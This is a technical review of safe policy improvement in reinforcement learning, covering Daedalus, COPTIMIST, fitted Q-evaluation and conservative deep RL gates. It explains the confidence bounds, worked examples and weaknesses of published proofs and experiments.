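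Setting data aside for the test avoids the problem, because only one candidate is evaluated on it. Testing on four fifths of the data instead of all of it widens the main term of the bound by about 12%, however many policies the search considered. Theocharous and colleagues add another split in an advertising system whose learning algorithm tends to oscillate between good and bad policies. They train on one group of users, pick the best resulting policy on a second, and run the final evaluation on a third.

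### Repeating the test

A learner that explores has to repeat this process. Daedalus, the repeated version, keeps a list of accepted policies that starts with only the initial policy. In each iteration it runs the policy on the list with the highest predicted performance, divides the new trajectories between the training and test sets, and looks for another candidate that passes the safety test. Whenever it accepts a policy, it empties the test set.

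The guarantee is that each iteration has at most a δ chance of adding a bad policy to the list. The 2015 paper put the chance of at least one bad policy in k iterations at no more than 2δ. Thomas (2017), in *Errata for “High Confidence Policy Improvement”, ICML 2015*, corrected this to kδ, the figure already in his thesis. With δ = 0.05, the corrected bound reaches 100% after 20 iterations and no longer limits the risk. Thomas leaves open whether the slightly tighter bound 1 − (1 − δ)ᵏ holds, because the tests share training data and are not independent.

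The conservative condition in the previous section is stricter because it limits the total error probability over all episodes to δ. To meet it with Daedalus at a total risk of 5%, an operator who runs one test a day for a year has to run each test at δ = 0.05/365. This increases the main term of the truncated bound by about 60% and makes the term for the cap 2.6 times as large.

Emptying the test set leaves little data for each new test. Daedalus2 keeps all the data, so its test set grows and its bounds tighten, but the bounds are no longer strictly valid. Suppose policy A passes a test on the first week's test data and runs in the second week, and its trajectories help determine the next candidate, B. When Daedalus2 tests B on data that include the first week's, those data have already influenced the choice of B, so the importance-weighted returns may be biased estimates of B's value.

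Thomas and colleagues argue that the effect is small because the old test data influence B mainly through a single decision, whether to run A. They recommend Daedalus2 in practice and expect the truncated bound to be conservative enough to outweigh the bias. This is plausible for a few iterations, but they do not bound how the bias accumulates over hundreds. The argument is also weaker for BCa, which has little conservatism to offset the bias. The guarantee for Daedalus2 with the truncated bound holds strictly only until the first policy change.

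### How much data the test needed

In the Mountain Car experiments, the floor was the initial policy's estimated performance and δ was 0.05. When the algorithm ran once on a fixed data set with the truncated bound, it never changed the policy with 50 trajectories but improved it with 900. With cross-validation, 400 trajectories were enough. With 5,000 trajectories, all three bounds led to an optimal policy. In the repeated experiments with Daedalus2, the BCa versions found improvements after as few as 50 trajectories.

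Running the algorithm repeatedly, as Daedalus2 does, made better use of the data. With 200 trajectories and either the t-test or BCa, a single run reached an average return of about 0.6 on a scale from 0 to 1, while Daedalus2 reached between 0.7 and 0.86. Each accepted policy collects data that is closer to what even better policies would produce, so the bounds for those policies are tighter.

Thomas and colleagues also measured how often Daedalus2 wrongly accepted a policy. The rate was below 0.6% in Mountain Car with every bound, against the 5% allowed, and zero in a small grid world and in an advertising simulation. These figures are reassuring about the reuse of test data, but the problems made such errors unlikely. The initial policies left a lot of room for improvement, and accepting a candidate far above the floor is not an error. The advertising results also come from only ten runs.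 A harder test would start from a well-tuned policy, which most changes would make worse.

### Later algorithms built on the same test

Berducci and Grosu (2022), in *Safe Policy Improvement in Constrained Markov Decision Processes*, apply the t-test to costs instead of rewards. A new policy may run only if the upper bound on each of its expected costs is below a threshold, such as the estimated cost of the current policy. They divide δ equally among the constraints so that the total risk stays at δ.

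Their algorithm splits the data as before, but it can test many candidates on the same test set within one iteration. It updates the policy a few times on the training set, tests it, and repeats both steps if the policy fails. Their proof accounts for the number of constraints but not the number of attempts, so the multiple comparisons problem returns. With 20 attempts, the union bound they use for the constraints would give a risk of up to 20δ.

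Switching from rewards to costs creates a second difficulty. Importance sampling over long episodes usually gives an estimate that is too low, because the heavily weighted trajectories are missing from the sample. An underestimate is conservative for rewards, but for costs it makes a dangerous policy look safe. The t-test's margin for error does not help much, since a sample without the heavy weights also has a small standard deviation. The operator could avoid this by computing a lower bound on the cost *saved* relative to the worst possible cost, which can be treated as a reward.

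Berducci and Grosu tested the method on a 200-step task of balancing a pole on a cart, with five runs per setting. At a well-chosen learning rate, it learned more slowly than an ordinary policy-gradient method. At a rate ten times higher, the ordinary method's performance fluctuated widely, while the version with the safety test improved steadily. This is evidence that the test can stop destructive updates in a simple problem, though five runs are too few to verify a 5% error rate.

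*Diverse Exploration for Fast and Safe Policy Improvement* (Cohen, Yu and Wright, 2018) addresses a different weakness. Data from a single policy give low-variance estimates only for candidates that resemble it, so those candidates pass the safety test most easily. The learner then runs one of them, gathers similar data, and keeps choosing similar policies even if much better ones exist.

Cohen and colleagues' algorithm runs several accepted policies at once. It trains one candidate on the whole training set and the others on versions resampled with replacement, so that the candidates differ. It tests them all with the t-test and divides the next batch of trajectories equally among those that pass. Cohen and colleagues prove that, when future candidates are unknown, equal division is the best worst-case choice for keeping the variances of the candidates' estimates similar. The average variance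 is the same as the expected average from picking one of the policies at random, so the benefit is a fairer chance for unfamiliar candidates.

Testing several candidates on one test set again raises the multiple comparisons problem. Cohen and colleagues use the Benjamini–Hochberg procedure, which limits the expected share of false passes among the policies that pass, a weaker guarantee than limiting the chance of any false pass. They also never empty the test set, so their algorithm has the same circularity as Daedalus2. Their floor is a lower confidence bound on how the deployed policies have performed, so with little data, a candidate somewhat worse than the current policies can meet it. Daoudi and colleagues instead hold candidates to an upper bound on the baseline's performance.

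In a grid world with 40 trajectories per iteration, the version that runs several policies reached an optimal policy after 16 iterations on average, against 22 for the version that runs a single policy. The several-policy version found an optimal policy in all 50 runs, while the single-policy version failed in five. Running several policies raised total reward during learning by 12% in the grid world, but by only 5% in Mountain Car and 3% in Acrobot, where the task is to swing up a jointed arm. In those two problems, the candidates were mixtures weighted 90% toward the old policy, because candidates that differed more from it took many more iterations to pass the safety test. Error rates were well below 5% throughout.

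Data logged under several behaviour policies also allows a better estimator. Cohen and colleagues weight each trajectory against only the policy that produced it, while COPTIMIST, the algorithm for which Daoudi and colleagues prove their guarantee, weights it against all the behaviour policies together.

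## Conservative exploration with a proof: COPTIMIST

Optimistic versions of Q-learning give bounds only for the best policy, but the gate needs a lower bound for the candidate. Suppose such an algorithm shows that the best policy for the cooling plant is worth between 105 and 115 a day. No policy can beat the best one, so 115 is also an upper bound for the candidate. But 105 is not a lower bound for the candidate, which may be worth only 60. Daoudi and colleagues therefore ruled out Q-learning as the basis of their gate and used importance sampling instead, which, unlike CUCBVI, needs no model of the environment.

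COPTIMIST adds a safety gate to OPTIMIST, a learner that Papini, Metelli and colleagues introduced in *Optimistic Policy Optimization via Multiple Importance Sampling* (2019). OPTIMIST treats each policy as an arm of a bandit. An ordinary bandit algorithm learns about an arm only by pulling it, which doesn't work when there are infinitely many policies. OPTIMIST instead uses the trajectories of every policy it has run to estimate the value of all the others. In a simple control problem with 100 policies and 5,000 episodes, it had much lower regret than UCB1, a standard algorithm that treats the arms as unrelated.

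### Pooling the trajectories of several policies

The importance weight in the previous section divides a trajectory's probability under the candidate by its probability under the one policy that produced it. *Multiple importance sampling* is the extension to data from several policies. OPTIMIST and COPTIMIST use a version called the balance heuristic, which divides by the average probability under all N policies run so far, counting repeated policies each time:

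w(τ) = P(τ|π) / [(P(τ|π₁) + … + P(τ|π_N)) / N]

Suppose the learner has run two policies equally often, and a trajectory has probability 0.01 under the first, 0.04 under the second, and 0.05 under the candidate. The average in the denominator is 0.025, so the weight is 2, whichever policy produced the trajectory. With only the first policy in the denominator, the weight would be 5.

As before, the unknown environment factors cancel, but the learner has to store every policy it has run to compute the denominator. A trajectory's weight can no longer become very large just because one policy rarely produces it, provided that another policy produces it more often. If the candidate itself ran in a tenth of the episodes, no weight can exceed 10.

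The *Robust Balance Heuristic* also caps each weight at a number C:

Ĵ(π) = (1/N) · Σ min{C, w(τᵢ)} · R(τᵢ)

The cap reduces variance but lowers the estimate on average, as in High-Confidence Policy Improvement. Papini and colleagues use a formula that raises the cap as data accumulate, so this bias fades.

### How far the estimate can be from the truth

The uncertainty depends on how much the candidate's trajectories differ from those in the record. Papini and colleagues measure this with the *Rényi divergence*. In its most common form, the exponentiated divergence d is the average of w² over the pooled policies, before any capping. It equals 1 if the candidate produces the same trajectories as the pool, and it is the same second moment that reached 141 after ten steps in the pump example. With probability at least 1 − δ, the error of Ĵ in a given direction is at most

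β = R_max · (√2 + 4/3) · √(d · ln(1/δ) / N)

where R_max is the largest possible return. The corresponding cap is C = √(N · d / ln(1/δ)). For returns between 0 and 1 and δ = 0.05, the formula gives these margins:

| Divergence d | β after 1,000 episodes | Episodes needed for β = 0.05 |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.15 | 9,000 |
| 2 | 0.21 | 18,000 |
| 10 | 0.48 | 90,000 |
| 141 | 1.79 | 1,300,000 |

*Policy Optimization as Online Learning with Mediator Feedback* (Metelli, Papini and colleagues, 2020) defines the effective number of trajectories as N divided by d. With d = 2, a thousand trajectories from other policies are worth about 500 from the candidate itself. The paper proves that the effective number is never smaller than the number of times the candidate has run, so adding other policies' data does not worsen the variance bound.

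The formula above is the case ε = 1 of a more general bound. For ε between 0 and 1, the bound requires only the average of w^(1+ε) to be finite, which helps if a few enormous weights make the average of w² infinite. But β then shrinks more slowly, in proportion to N^(−ε/(1+ε)). Daoudi and colleagues also state the general bound but misprint the divergence, the pooled average and the cap; Papini and colleagues give the correct formulas.

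R_max can matter as much as the divergence. In the cooling plant with an energy allowance of 1,000, the baseline earns 100, but a plant that used no energy would earn the largest possible return, 1,000. After 1,000 days with d = 2, β is 213, more than twice the baseline's value. Even a candidate with an estimate of 150 would have a lower bound below zero, which is useless because returns cannot be negative.

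A smaller constant in the lower bound would make the gate less cautious. The bound needs to protect only against overestimates. Because capping makes these rarer, Papini and colleagues can prove a smaller constant for them, √2 + 1/3. *Conservative Optimistic Policy Optimization via Multiple Importance Sampling*, the first version of COPTIMIST, uses this constant, but Daoudi and colleagues use the larger one for both overestimates and underestimates. With d = 2, the smaller constant would cut the 18,000 episodes to about 7,300.

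### Randomising the parameters instead of the actions

Computing β requires d, which for trajectories depends on the unknown environment. Papini and colleagues note that estimating d from samples would lose the guarantee and tends to be unstable. Their experiments, like those of Daoudi and colleagues, avoid this by randomising once per episode instead of at every step. Before each episode, the learner draws the policy parameters θ from a Gaussian distribution called a *hyperpolicy*, whose mean ξ it chooses. It keeps θ fixed until the episode ends.

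The importance weight then compares only the probabilities of drawing θ. The length of the episode drops out of it, and so does the growth of variance with the horizon. For two Gaussians with the same standard deviation σ, the divergence is

d = exp(|ξ − ξ′|² / σ²)

Two one-parameter hyperpolicies whose means are 0.83 standard deviations apart have d = 2. For a pool of several hyperpolicies, Papini and colleagues use the harmonic mean of the separate divergences as an upper bound on the pool's divergence. If half of the past episodes have d = 2 and the other half have d = 8,000, the harmonic mean is about 4, so unrelated data do little harm.

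The difficulty now depends on the number of parameters instead of the horizon. If the means differ by one standard deviation in each of ten parameters, d is e¹⁰, or about 22,000, and a neural network has thousands of parameters. *Conservative Optimistic Policy Optimization via Multiple Importance Sampling* also assumes that the baseline belongs to the learner's policy class, so with hyperpolicies the operator must accept a baseline whose parameters are drawn at random each episode. Someone would first have to find a parametrised version of Trane's rules that performs about as well.

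### What happens in each episode

COPTIMIST starts with a known baseline value J(π_b) and a class of policies or hyperpolicies. In episode k it proceeds as follows:

1. It computes Ĵ(π) + β(π) for every policy in the class and proposes the one with the highest sum.
2. It computes the lower bound Ĵ − β for the proposal and for every policy it has accepted in earlier episodes, using all the data collected so far. Each baseline episode counts at its known value.
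3. It adds up these figures and runs the proposal if the total reaches (1 − α) · k · J(π_b), and the baseline otherwise.

As with CUCBVI, the policy that COPTIMIST ranks highest may be among the least likely to pass. Suppose the budget is low and the next policy needs a lower bound of at least 0.2. Policy A has an estimate of 0.45 and a margin of 0.4, and policy B has an estimate of 0.55 and a margin of 0.1. COPTIMIST proposes A because its upper bound is 0.85, compared with 0.65 for B. A's lower bound is only 0.05, so it fails and the baseline runs, even though B would have passed with a lower bound of 0.45.

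*Conservative Optimistic Policy Optimization via Multiple Importance Sampling* includes an improved version that first finds all policies that would pass and then picks the one with the highest upper bound. This version would run B. It wastes fewer episodes on the baseline when the most uncertain policies also have the highest upper bounds. It is hard to see why Daoudi and colleagues dropped it.

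### The theorem and the end of the baseline episodes

Daoudi and colleagues' theorem has two parts. With probability at least 1 − δ, the conservative condition holds after every episode. In addition, the regret over K episodes grows, for ε = 1 and apart from logarithms, no faster than

√K + Δ / [αJ(π_b) · (αJ(π_b) + Δ)]

where Δ is the difference in value between the best policy in the class and the baseline. The first term is what OPTIMIST would incur without a gate. The second is the price of running the baseline, and it rises as α shrinks.

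The theorem rests on three assumptions:

- The baseline is not already optimal, so Δ is above zero.
- The divergence between any policy in the class and any possible pool of earlier policies is at most some finite number v.
- The policy parameters lie in a bounded region, and a small change in them changes the value only a little. A finite class of policies does not need this assumption.

Baseline episodes stop because the proposed policy always has the highest upper bound. If the bounds hold, this upper bound is at least the value of the best policy, J*. The proposal's lower bound is 2β below its upper bound, and so it is at least J* − 2β. A proposal pays for itself, without drawing on the budget, once its lower bound reaches (1 − α)J(π_b). This is certain to happen when

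2β ≤ Δ + αJ(π_b)

The second assumption makes β shrink for every policy as data accumulate, even if all the data come from the baseline. So after some episode, every proposal adds to the budget, and the gate no longer needs to fall back.

With a baseline of 0.5, a best policy of 0.55 and α = 0.1, the right-hand side is 0.05 + 0.05 = 0.1, so β has to fall to 0.05. According to the table, that takes 18,000 episodes with d = 2, or about 49 years for a cooling plant that supplies one trajectory a day. Proposals can run before then by using the budget that the baseline builds up, but the baseline has to keep refilling it.

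The regret bound is far looser. *Conservative Optimistic Policy Optimization via Multiple Importance Sampling* states a version with explicit constants for a finite policy class. With ten policies, v = 2, a baseline of 0.5 and α = 0.1, the term for the regret caused by caution is about 800,000 over 10,000 episodes. Each episode is worth at most 1, so the total return can't exceed 10,000, and the bound is as uninformative as the one for CUCBVI.

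The assumption about the divergence can also cause problems. Gaussian hyperpolicies with a fixed spread always satisfy it, and Papini and colleagues say that careful design can easily enforce it, but v can be very large because it has to cover the two most distant hyperpolicies in the class. In the grid experiment described below, the means range from −5 to 5 with σ = 1, which gives v = e¹⁰⁰, or about 10⁴³. For Mountain Car, with the standard deviations that Papini and colleagues used, v is about 10⁹⁶.

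Metelli and colleagues also show how strong this assumption is. If there are finitely many policies and all the divergences between them are finite, the expected regret of OPTIMIST eventually stops growing. The same is true of a greedy learner that never deliberately explores, because data from any policy is eventually enough to estimate the value of every other. But in their simulations, the greedy learner's regret grew almost linearly when v was finite but very large. The proof only requires v to be finite, but a learner with a realistic amount of data needs it to be small.

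### Policies chosen from the data that test them

The bound β applies to a fixed policy and to independent trajectories from other fixed policies. COPTIMIST meets neither condition. It has no separate test set, so it tests each proposed policy on the data it searched to find that policy, which brings back the multiple comparisons problem.

A standard remedy for a finite class is the union bound, which divides the permitted error among all policies and episodes. Daoudi and colleagues set the error probability in episode k to 3δ/(π²k²·n), where n is the number of policies and π is 3.14159…. All the bounds then hold together with probability at least 1 − δ, whichever policy the search picks. This widens the margin. With 100 policies, d = 2 and a total δ of 0.05, β after 1,000 episodes is 0.58 instead of 0.21, and reaching 0.05 takes about 200,000 episodes instead of 18,000.

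The proof is incomplete for a continuous policy class. It uses a union bound over a grid of policy parameters, which exists only in the proof, to ensure that the algorithm does not underestimate the best policy. For the proposed policy, however, it applies a bound meant for a fixed policy, even though the learner used the data to choose the proposal. The gate relies on this bound. The proof also covers each policy's estimate only in the episode in which the learner proposed it, although the gate re-estimates all earlier policies each time. A variant called COPTIMIST 2 searches an actual grid that becomes finer over time, and a union bound over the points of that grid could repair both faults.

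A union bound does not solve the second problem, which is that the trajectories are not independent. The result of one episode influences which policy runs next, and that policy then enters the denominator of the weight for the earlier trajectory. Suppose each episode consists of one choice, which earns 1 if it is right and 0 if it is wrong. Policy A is right 90% of the time and policy B 50%. The learner runs B first, repeats it after a success, and switches to A after a failure. It then estimates A's value from the two episodes:

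- After a first success (probability 0.5), the average probability of a right choice under the two policies run is 0.5. Each success gets a weight of 0.9/0.5 = 1.8, and the expected estimate is 1.8 · (1 + 0.5)/2 = 1.35.
- After a first failure (probability 0.5), the average is 0.7. The weight is 0.9/0.7 = 1.29, and the expected estimate is 1.29 · (0 + 0.9)/2 = 0.58.

The overall average is 0.96, so the balance heuristic overestimates A's true value of 0.9, although it is unbiased when the policies are fixed in advance. Weighting each trajectory only against the policy that produced it would remove this bias but bring back the higher variance.

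The published proof therefore does not fully prove the theorem. COPTIMIST may still meet the conservative condition in practice, because the proven margins are usually wide enough to absorb a bias of a few percent. An operator who narrows the margins to make the algorithm usable can no longer count on this.

### The grid, the stockroom and the car

Daoudi and colleagues first compared COPTIMIST with CUCBVI on a three-by-four grid, with α = 0.1 and the baseline that Garcelon and colleagues used. An episode lasts ten steps, with a reward of 0.5 for reaching the goal and a penalty of 1 for falling into the trap. They computed the true values and found that neither algorithm ever violated the condition, but CUCBVI had lower regret.

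COPTIMIST lost to CUCBVI despite a large advantage. Daoudi and colleagues built its policy class from an optimal policy for the grid, so it only had to learn how often to follow that policy, while CUCBVI had to learn the right action in each square. But tabular methods suit a grid this small, and Daoudi and colleagues had expected a model-based method to win. The penalty for the trap also violates the assumption that returns are never negative. When a heavily weighted trajectory has a negative return, capping its weight raises the estimate, so the gate can overestimate the value of a policy that often falls into the trap.

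The grid shows that pooling works as intended. In a run of 550 episodes, COPTIMIST chose one policy 170 times, and the confidence interval narrowed for closely related policies as well. Raising σ made learning faster because the hyperpolicies overlapped more. But a hyperpolicy with a large σ often draws parameters far from the desired ones.

*Conservative Optimistic Policy Optimization via Multiple Importance Sampling* provides stronger evidence for the gate in an inventory problem. Each month a manager with room for six items decides how many to order. The baseline and the optimal policy both order only when stock falls below a threshold, but they use different numbers. OPTIMIST could choose only among linear policies, which cannot imitate a threshold well. Over 10,000 steps and 20 runs, it did worse than the baseline and did not recover. With the gate and α = 0.1, performance stayed close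 to the baseline's but did not improve on it. If no policy in the learner's class beats the baseline, the theorem's first assumption fails, and the gate should keep falling back to the baseline.

Daoudi and colleagues' second experiment used Continuous Mountain Car, a version of the car problem from the previous section in which the force is a real number. Episodes last up to 300 steps. The policy has two parameters, and the baseline, with a value of 17, came from a half-finished run of OPTIMIST. With α = 0.5, the learner had to average at least 8.5 per episode. With β capped at 20, COPTIMIST 2 never violated this condition and did almost as well as OPTIMIST, which learned faster but spent some time below the minimum.

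Limiting β to 20 gives up the proven bound. Daoudi and colleagues first tried a limit of 100, but the learner then needed more than 5,000 episodes to converge. It found good policies but rarely ran them, because each run used too much of the budget. Reaching the top of the hill earns 100 minus a penalty for the force used, so even an excellent policy may be worth only 90. With a margin of 100, the gate counts this policy as −10, which is 18.5 below the required 8.5. Each baseline episode adds 8.5 to the budget, so it takes more than two of them to make up for one run of the policy. With a margin of 20, the gate counts the same policy as 70, and each run adds 61.5 to the budget.

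The limit also changes how the learner explores. If β exceeds the limit for every policy, they all get the same bonus of 20, so the learner proposes the policy with the highest estimate.

Daoudi and colleagues conclude that the original confidence intervals may be too wide. That is very likely, but the experiment does not establish that a limit of 20 is wide enough. They chose that limit after seeing 100 fail on the same problem, averaged over only five runs, and allowed the learner to lose half of the baseline's value. An operator with a live system would have to choose the limit before the first episode, without knowing which limit is safe.

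Even with a suitable limit, the search for the highest upper bound restricts COPTIMIST 2 to very few parameters. At the setting used for Mountain Car, the grid has 18 points per parameter after 5,000 episodes. Two parameters give 324 hyperpolicies to compare, and twenty would give about 10²⁵. Metelli and colleagues replace the search with random sampling in an algorithm called RANDOMIST, whose computing time grows only linearly with the number of parameters. Their version for continuous parameters has neither a regret guarantee nor a gate. Daoudi and colleagues keep the gate for neural networks but give up importance sampling.

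## The general recipe for deep reinforcement learning

Daoudi and colleagues give three reasons why COPTIMIST does not scale to large problems:

- To find the policy with the highest upper bound, the algorithm has to search the whole policy class, which becomes impractical as the class grows.
- The margin β depends on the Rényi divergence, which may be impossible to compute or bound for policies other than Gaussian hyperpolicies.
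- If most policies in the class produce very different trajectories, the data from one say little about the others, and COPTIMIST has to try them almost one by one.

Their recipe for deep reinforcement learning keeps the gate and lets the user choose the other components: a learning agent that proposes candidate policies, an off-policy evaluation method that estimates their values, and a measure of the uncertainty in those estimates. The conservative condition combines these three components. Any learning agent will work, because the gate requires only the candidate policy and the recorded trajectories.

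### The loop in detail

The procedure first runs the baseline and stores its trajectories to give the learner and the evaluator initial data. Daoudi and colleagues do not fix the number of these episodes. The episodes do not count toward the condition, so the learner begins with no budget.

Every later episode follows the five steps from the first section: propose, estimate, lower the estimate, compare and run. In the pseudocode, the evaluator uses the latest data to estimate the candidate and re-estimate all policies from earlier episodes, so the program must store a copy of each policy as well as all the trajectories. If the candidate fails, the baseline runs, and later sums count the baseline for that episode instead of the candidate. The chosen policy runs for the whole episode without intervention from the gate.

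When a candidate is rejected, the learning agent keeps the candidate's network and continues to train it. This works best with an off-policy learner, which can learn from the baseline's trajectory and propose a different candidate the next day. Daoudi and colleagues recommend such learners but do not require them, and they also list REINFORCE, which normally updates a policy only from that policy's own trajectories. After a rejection, REINFORCE would have no new data it could use, so it would propose the same candidate every day until the baseline had built up enough budget to allow it.

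### Fitted Q-evaluation

Importance sampling would fit into this loop, but Daoudi and colleagues decide against it because its variance grows with the length of the episode and it often requires the operator to keep the policies that produced the data. They instead use *fitted Q-evaluation* (FQE), which estimates the candidate's Q-function by regression and does not require those policies.

Le, Voloshin and Yue (2019), in *Batch Policy Learning under Constraints*, introduced FQE to check whether a policy learned from old data would respect constraints such as keeping a simulated car in its lane. They say regression-based methods may be biased but have much lower variance than importance sampling. Kostrikov and Nachum (2020), in *Statistical Bootstrapping for Uncertainty Estimation in Off-Policy Evaluation*, argue that a reliable bound matters more than an unbiased estimate when safety is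 the concern.

FQE works backwards from the end of the episode:

1. Set the value of everything after the last step to zero.
2. For each recorded transition at the last step, from state s with action a to reward r and next state s′, compute the target y = r + Σ π(a′|s′) · Q̂(s′, a′). The sum runs over the actions a′ that the candidate π might take next, and Q̂ is the estimate for the following step.
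3. Fit a function that predicts y from s and a with the smallest mean squared error. This is the new Q̂.
4. Move back one step and repeat, until the first step of the episode.
5. Average the first-step Q̂ over the states in which episodes start, using the candidate's own actions.

Suppose a day in the cooling plant has only two steps, a morning and an afternoon. At each step the plant runs one or two chillers. The record contains six days:

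| Day | Morning | Chillers | Reward | Building in the afternoon | Chillers | Reward |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | mild | 2 | 40 | cool | 2 | 60 |
| 2 | hot | 2 | 30 | cool | 2 | 60 |
| 3 | hot | 2 | 30 | warm | 2 | 50 |
| 4 | mild | 1 | 50 | cool | 1 | 74 |
| 5 | mild | 1 | 50 | warm | 1 | 56 |
| 6 | hot | 1 | 48 | warm | 1 | 52 |

The candidate runs two chillers in the morning, to precool the building, and one in the afternoon. With so few states, the regression is just averaging. FQE starts with the afternoon. Running one chiller earned 74 in a cool building and an average of 54 in a warm one.

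For the morning, FQE takes the three days with two chillers and adds to each morning's reward the value the candidate would get in the afternoon. The targets are 40 + 74 = 114 for day 1, 30 + 74 = 104 for day 2 and 30 + 54 = 84 for day 3. The candidate's value is therefore 114 on a mild morning and 94 on a hot one. Half of the recorded days began mild and half hot, so the estimate is 104, compared with an average of 100 in the record.

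None of the six days matches what the candidate would do, so importance sampling would give every day a weight of zero and estimate the value at zero. FQE combines the mornings of some days with the afternoons of others, which is valid if the state contains everything that matters for the future. If running two chillers in the morning also leaves the water tanks colder, and the state doesn't include tank temperature, the afternoons of days 4 to 6 are poor evidence of the candidate's value.

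FQE closely resembles fitted Q-iteration, which learns a policy by using the best next action in the target instead of the candidate's. Daoudi and colleagues write "fitted Q-iteration" in the pseudocode for their bootstrap, but their formula is the one for FQE. In this example, a gate built on fitted Q-iteration would use 108, the estimated value of the best policy, whichever candidate it was supposed to test.

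With real measurements, a neural network replaces the averages. The network outputs a number even for actions that nobody has tried in similar states, and that number may be badly wrong.

Versions of FQE also differ in how they treat time. The formula in Daoudi and colleagues fits each step's Q-function only to transitions from that step, so a 288-step day requires 288 regressions, each on a separate slice of the data. *Bootstrapping Fitted Q-Evaluation for Off-Policy Inference* (Hao, Ji and colleagues, 2021) uses all the transitions in every regression. This gives each regression 288 times as much data, but assumes that the same action in the same state has the same effect at any time of day.

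Le and colleagues' original version has no last step. It starts from an arbitrary function, repeats the regression on all transitions and uses a discount factor γ. Daoudi and colleagues also use discounted values in their deep-learning experiments, although their condition concerns total reward. If γ is 0.99, the last reading of a 288-step day counts about 6% as much as the first. The gate would therefore overrate a candidate that saves energy in the morning and wastes it in the evening.

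### Two ways to lower the estimate

The first measure of uncertainty is the *resampling bootstrap*. The program runs FQE on the whole data set to get an estimate v̂. It then draws b new data sets of the same size from the original, with replacement, and runs FQE on each to get v̂₁, …, v̂_b. Let q be the 1 − δ/2 quantile of the differences v̂ᵢ − v̂, which is the number that only a fraction δ/2 of them exceed. The pessimistic estimate is

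v̂ − q

Say v̂ is 104, δ is 0.1, and 5 of 100 re-estimates exceed 124. Then q is 20 and the pessimistic estimate is 84. The highest re-estimates determine the lower bound because the method assumes that re-estimates miss the original estimate in the same way as the original misses the truth. If resampling can push the estimate up by 20, chance may already have pushed the original up by 20. The formula also corrects for some bias. If resampling raises the estimate by 5 on average, q rises by 5 and the bound falls by 5.

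Daoudi and colleagues draw individual transitions, as Kostrikov and Nachum do, but Hao and colleagues draw whole episodes because the steps within an episode depend on one another.

The second measure is an *ensemble*. The program trains M separate estimators with FQE, each on a random subset of the trajectories, and uses their disagreement:

pessimistic estimate = mean − λ · standard deviation

Suppose five estimators give 96, 100, 104, 108 and 112. The mean is 104 and the standard deviation is 5.7. With λ = 1 the pessimistic estimate is 98, and with λ = 5 it is 76. Daoudi and colleagues used five estimators and set λ to 1 in one task and 5 in another.

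The ensemble needs less compute than the bootstrap because five estimates are enough for a rough standard deviation, whereas even a crude 95% quantile requires at least 20. But λ does not correspond to any probability, so an operator who raises it from 1 to 5 knows only that the gate will be stricter. With the bootstrap, choosing δ = 0.1 sets an intended error rate of 10%, although the bound may not achieve it.

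### A stricter floor to offset overestimation

Value estimates from neural networks tend to be too high. In the ensemble version, Daoudi and colleagues therefore tighten the condition with a factor α_r between 0 and 1. The summed pessimistic estimates must reach

(1 − α_r · α) · (summed value of the baseline)

With α = 0.2, the learner may perform up to 20% worse than the baseline. With α_r = 0.5, the gate allows only a 10% loss, which raises the floor from 80% to 90% of the baseline's performance. A smaller α_r makes the gate stricter.

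For a baseline worth 100, this leaves a reserve of 10 per episode. If the pessimistic estimates are too high by at most 10 on average, the true total still reaches 80% of the baseline. But the learner waits longer, because after one baseline day the next candidate needs a pessimistic estimate of 80, instead of the 60 it would need without α_r.

Choosing α = 0.1 at the start would have the same effect on the gate, but a separate factor lets the operator state the loss the business tolerates and the correction for the estimator as two different numbers. The operator still has to guess the correction, because nobody knows in advance how much the networks will overestimate.

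As a further precaution, Daoudi and colleagues raise the baseline's value in the ensemble version by λ standard deviations, because that value is itself an estimate. If the baseline's estimators average 100 with a standard deviation of 2 and λ is 5, the gate uses 110, and 90% of that is 99.

### Conservative DQN

The first complete design combines DQN, FQE and the resampling bootstrap. The operator supplies the baseline policy, its value J(π_b), the conservative level α and a schedule for ε, the probability of a random action. Then the program does the following:

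1. It fills the replay memory with transitions from the baseline and gives the Q-network random weights.
2. In episode k, the candidate is DQN's current policy, with ε set to ε_k.
3. FQE and the bootstrap produce a pessimistic estimate of the candidate's value from the replay memory.
4. The program adds this figure to those from earlier episodes. If the total is below k · (1 − α) · J(π_b), the baseline replaces the candidate.
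5. The chosen policy runs, its trajectory joins the replay memory, and DQN trains its network on the enlarged memory.

The design keeps two kinds of Q-network. DQN's own network estimates the value of the best policy, without random actions, so it cannot be used to evaluate the candidate. FQE uses a separate Q-network to estimate the candidate's value as it would run, including its random actions.

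At the start, ε is near 1 and the network is untrained, so the first candidate behaves almost at random. If FQE is reasonably accurate, the gate rejects the candidate, the baseline runs, and the network learns from the baseline's data. But ε falls after each episode whether or not a candidate has run. If the gate blocks the first hundred candidates, the most exploratory policies never run. That protects performance, but the network may learn little about actions the baseline rarely takes.

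Daoudi and colleagues don't specify which value goes into the sum in step 4 after a rejection. It should be a value for the baseline, but the pseudocode calculates a pessimistic estimate only for the candidate. The sensible choice is the known value J(π_b). If an implementation mistakenly kept the rejected candidate's low estimate, the budget would shrink on the days that should refill it, and the gate might stay closed.

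### Conservative Ensemble SAC

For real-valued actions, the second design combines SAC with an ensemble. At the start of each episode, the program checks whether SAC's current policy meets the tightened condition. If the policy fails, the baseline replaces it. The program then collects one trajectory and trains SAC's actor and critic.

The main text trains the ensemble of evaluators with FQE, using a target that contains only reward. The pseudocode omits this step, so a reader could conclude that the gate reuses SAC's critics. That would save computing time, but SAC's critics include the entropy bonus for random behaviour, while J(π) counts only reward. The gate would then compare the wrong quantity with the baseline.

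Daoudi and colleagues also offer an optional change to SAC's own training, taken from Lee, Laskin and colleagues (2020), in *SUNRISE*. Early in training, the next-state estimate in a critic's target can be far off. The change multiplies the error on each transition by a weight

w = σ(−T · standard deviation) + 0.5

The standard deviation measures how much an ensemble of critics disagrees about the next state and action, T is a positive constant, and σ is the logistic function, which rises from 0 to 1 and equals 0.5 at zero. The weight w is 1 when the critics agree and approaches 0.5 when they disagree strongly, so an unreliable target has about half as much influence. This weighting can improve the candidates but does not make the gate's test stricter.

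Lee and colleagues use their ensemble to encourage exploration. Their agent picks the action with the highest mean plus λ standard deviations, so it favors unfamiliar actions on which the ensemble disagrees. The gate counts disagreement against a policy, so a learner that combined this rule with the gate would often propose candidates that the gate rejects, as COPTIMIST does.

### What the test costs to compute

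In the general loop, every test covers the candidate and all earlier policies. With k policies, including the candidate, and b resamples, each test takes k(b + 1) runs of FQE, because each policy needs one run on the original data and one on each resample. An ensemble of M estimators needs kM runs. These figures are upper limits, because the program can skip the baseline if its value is known.

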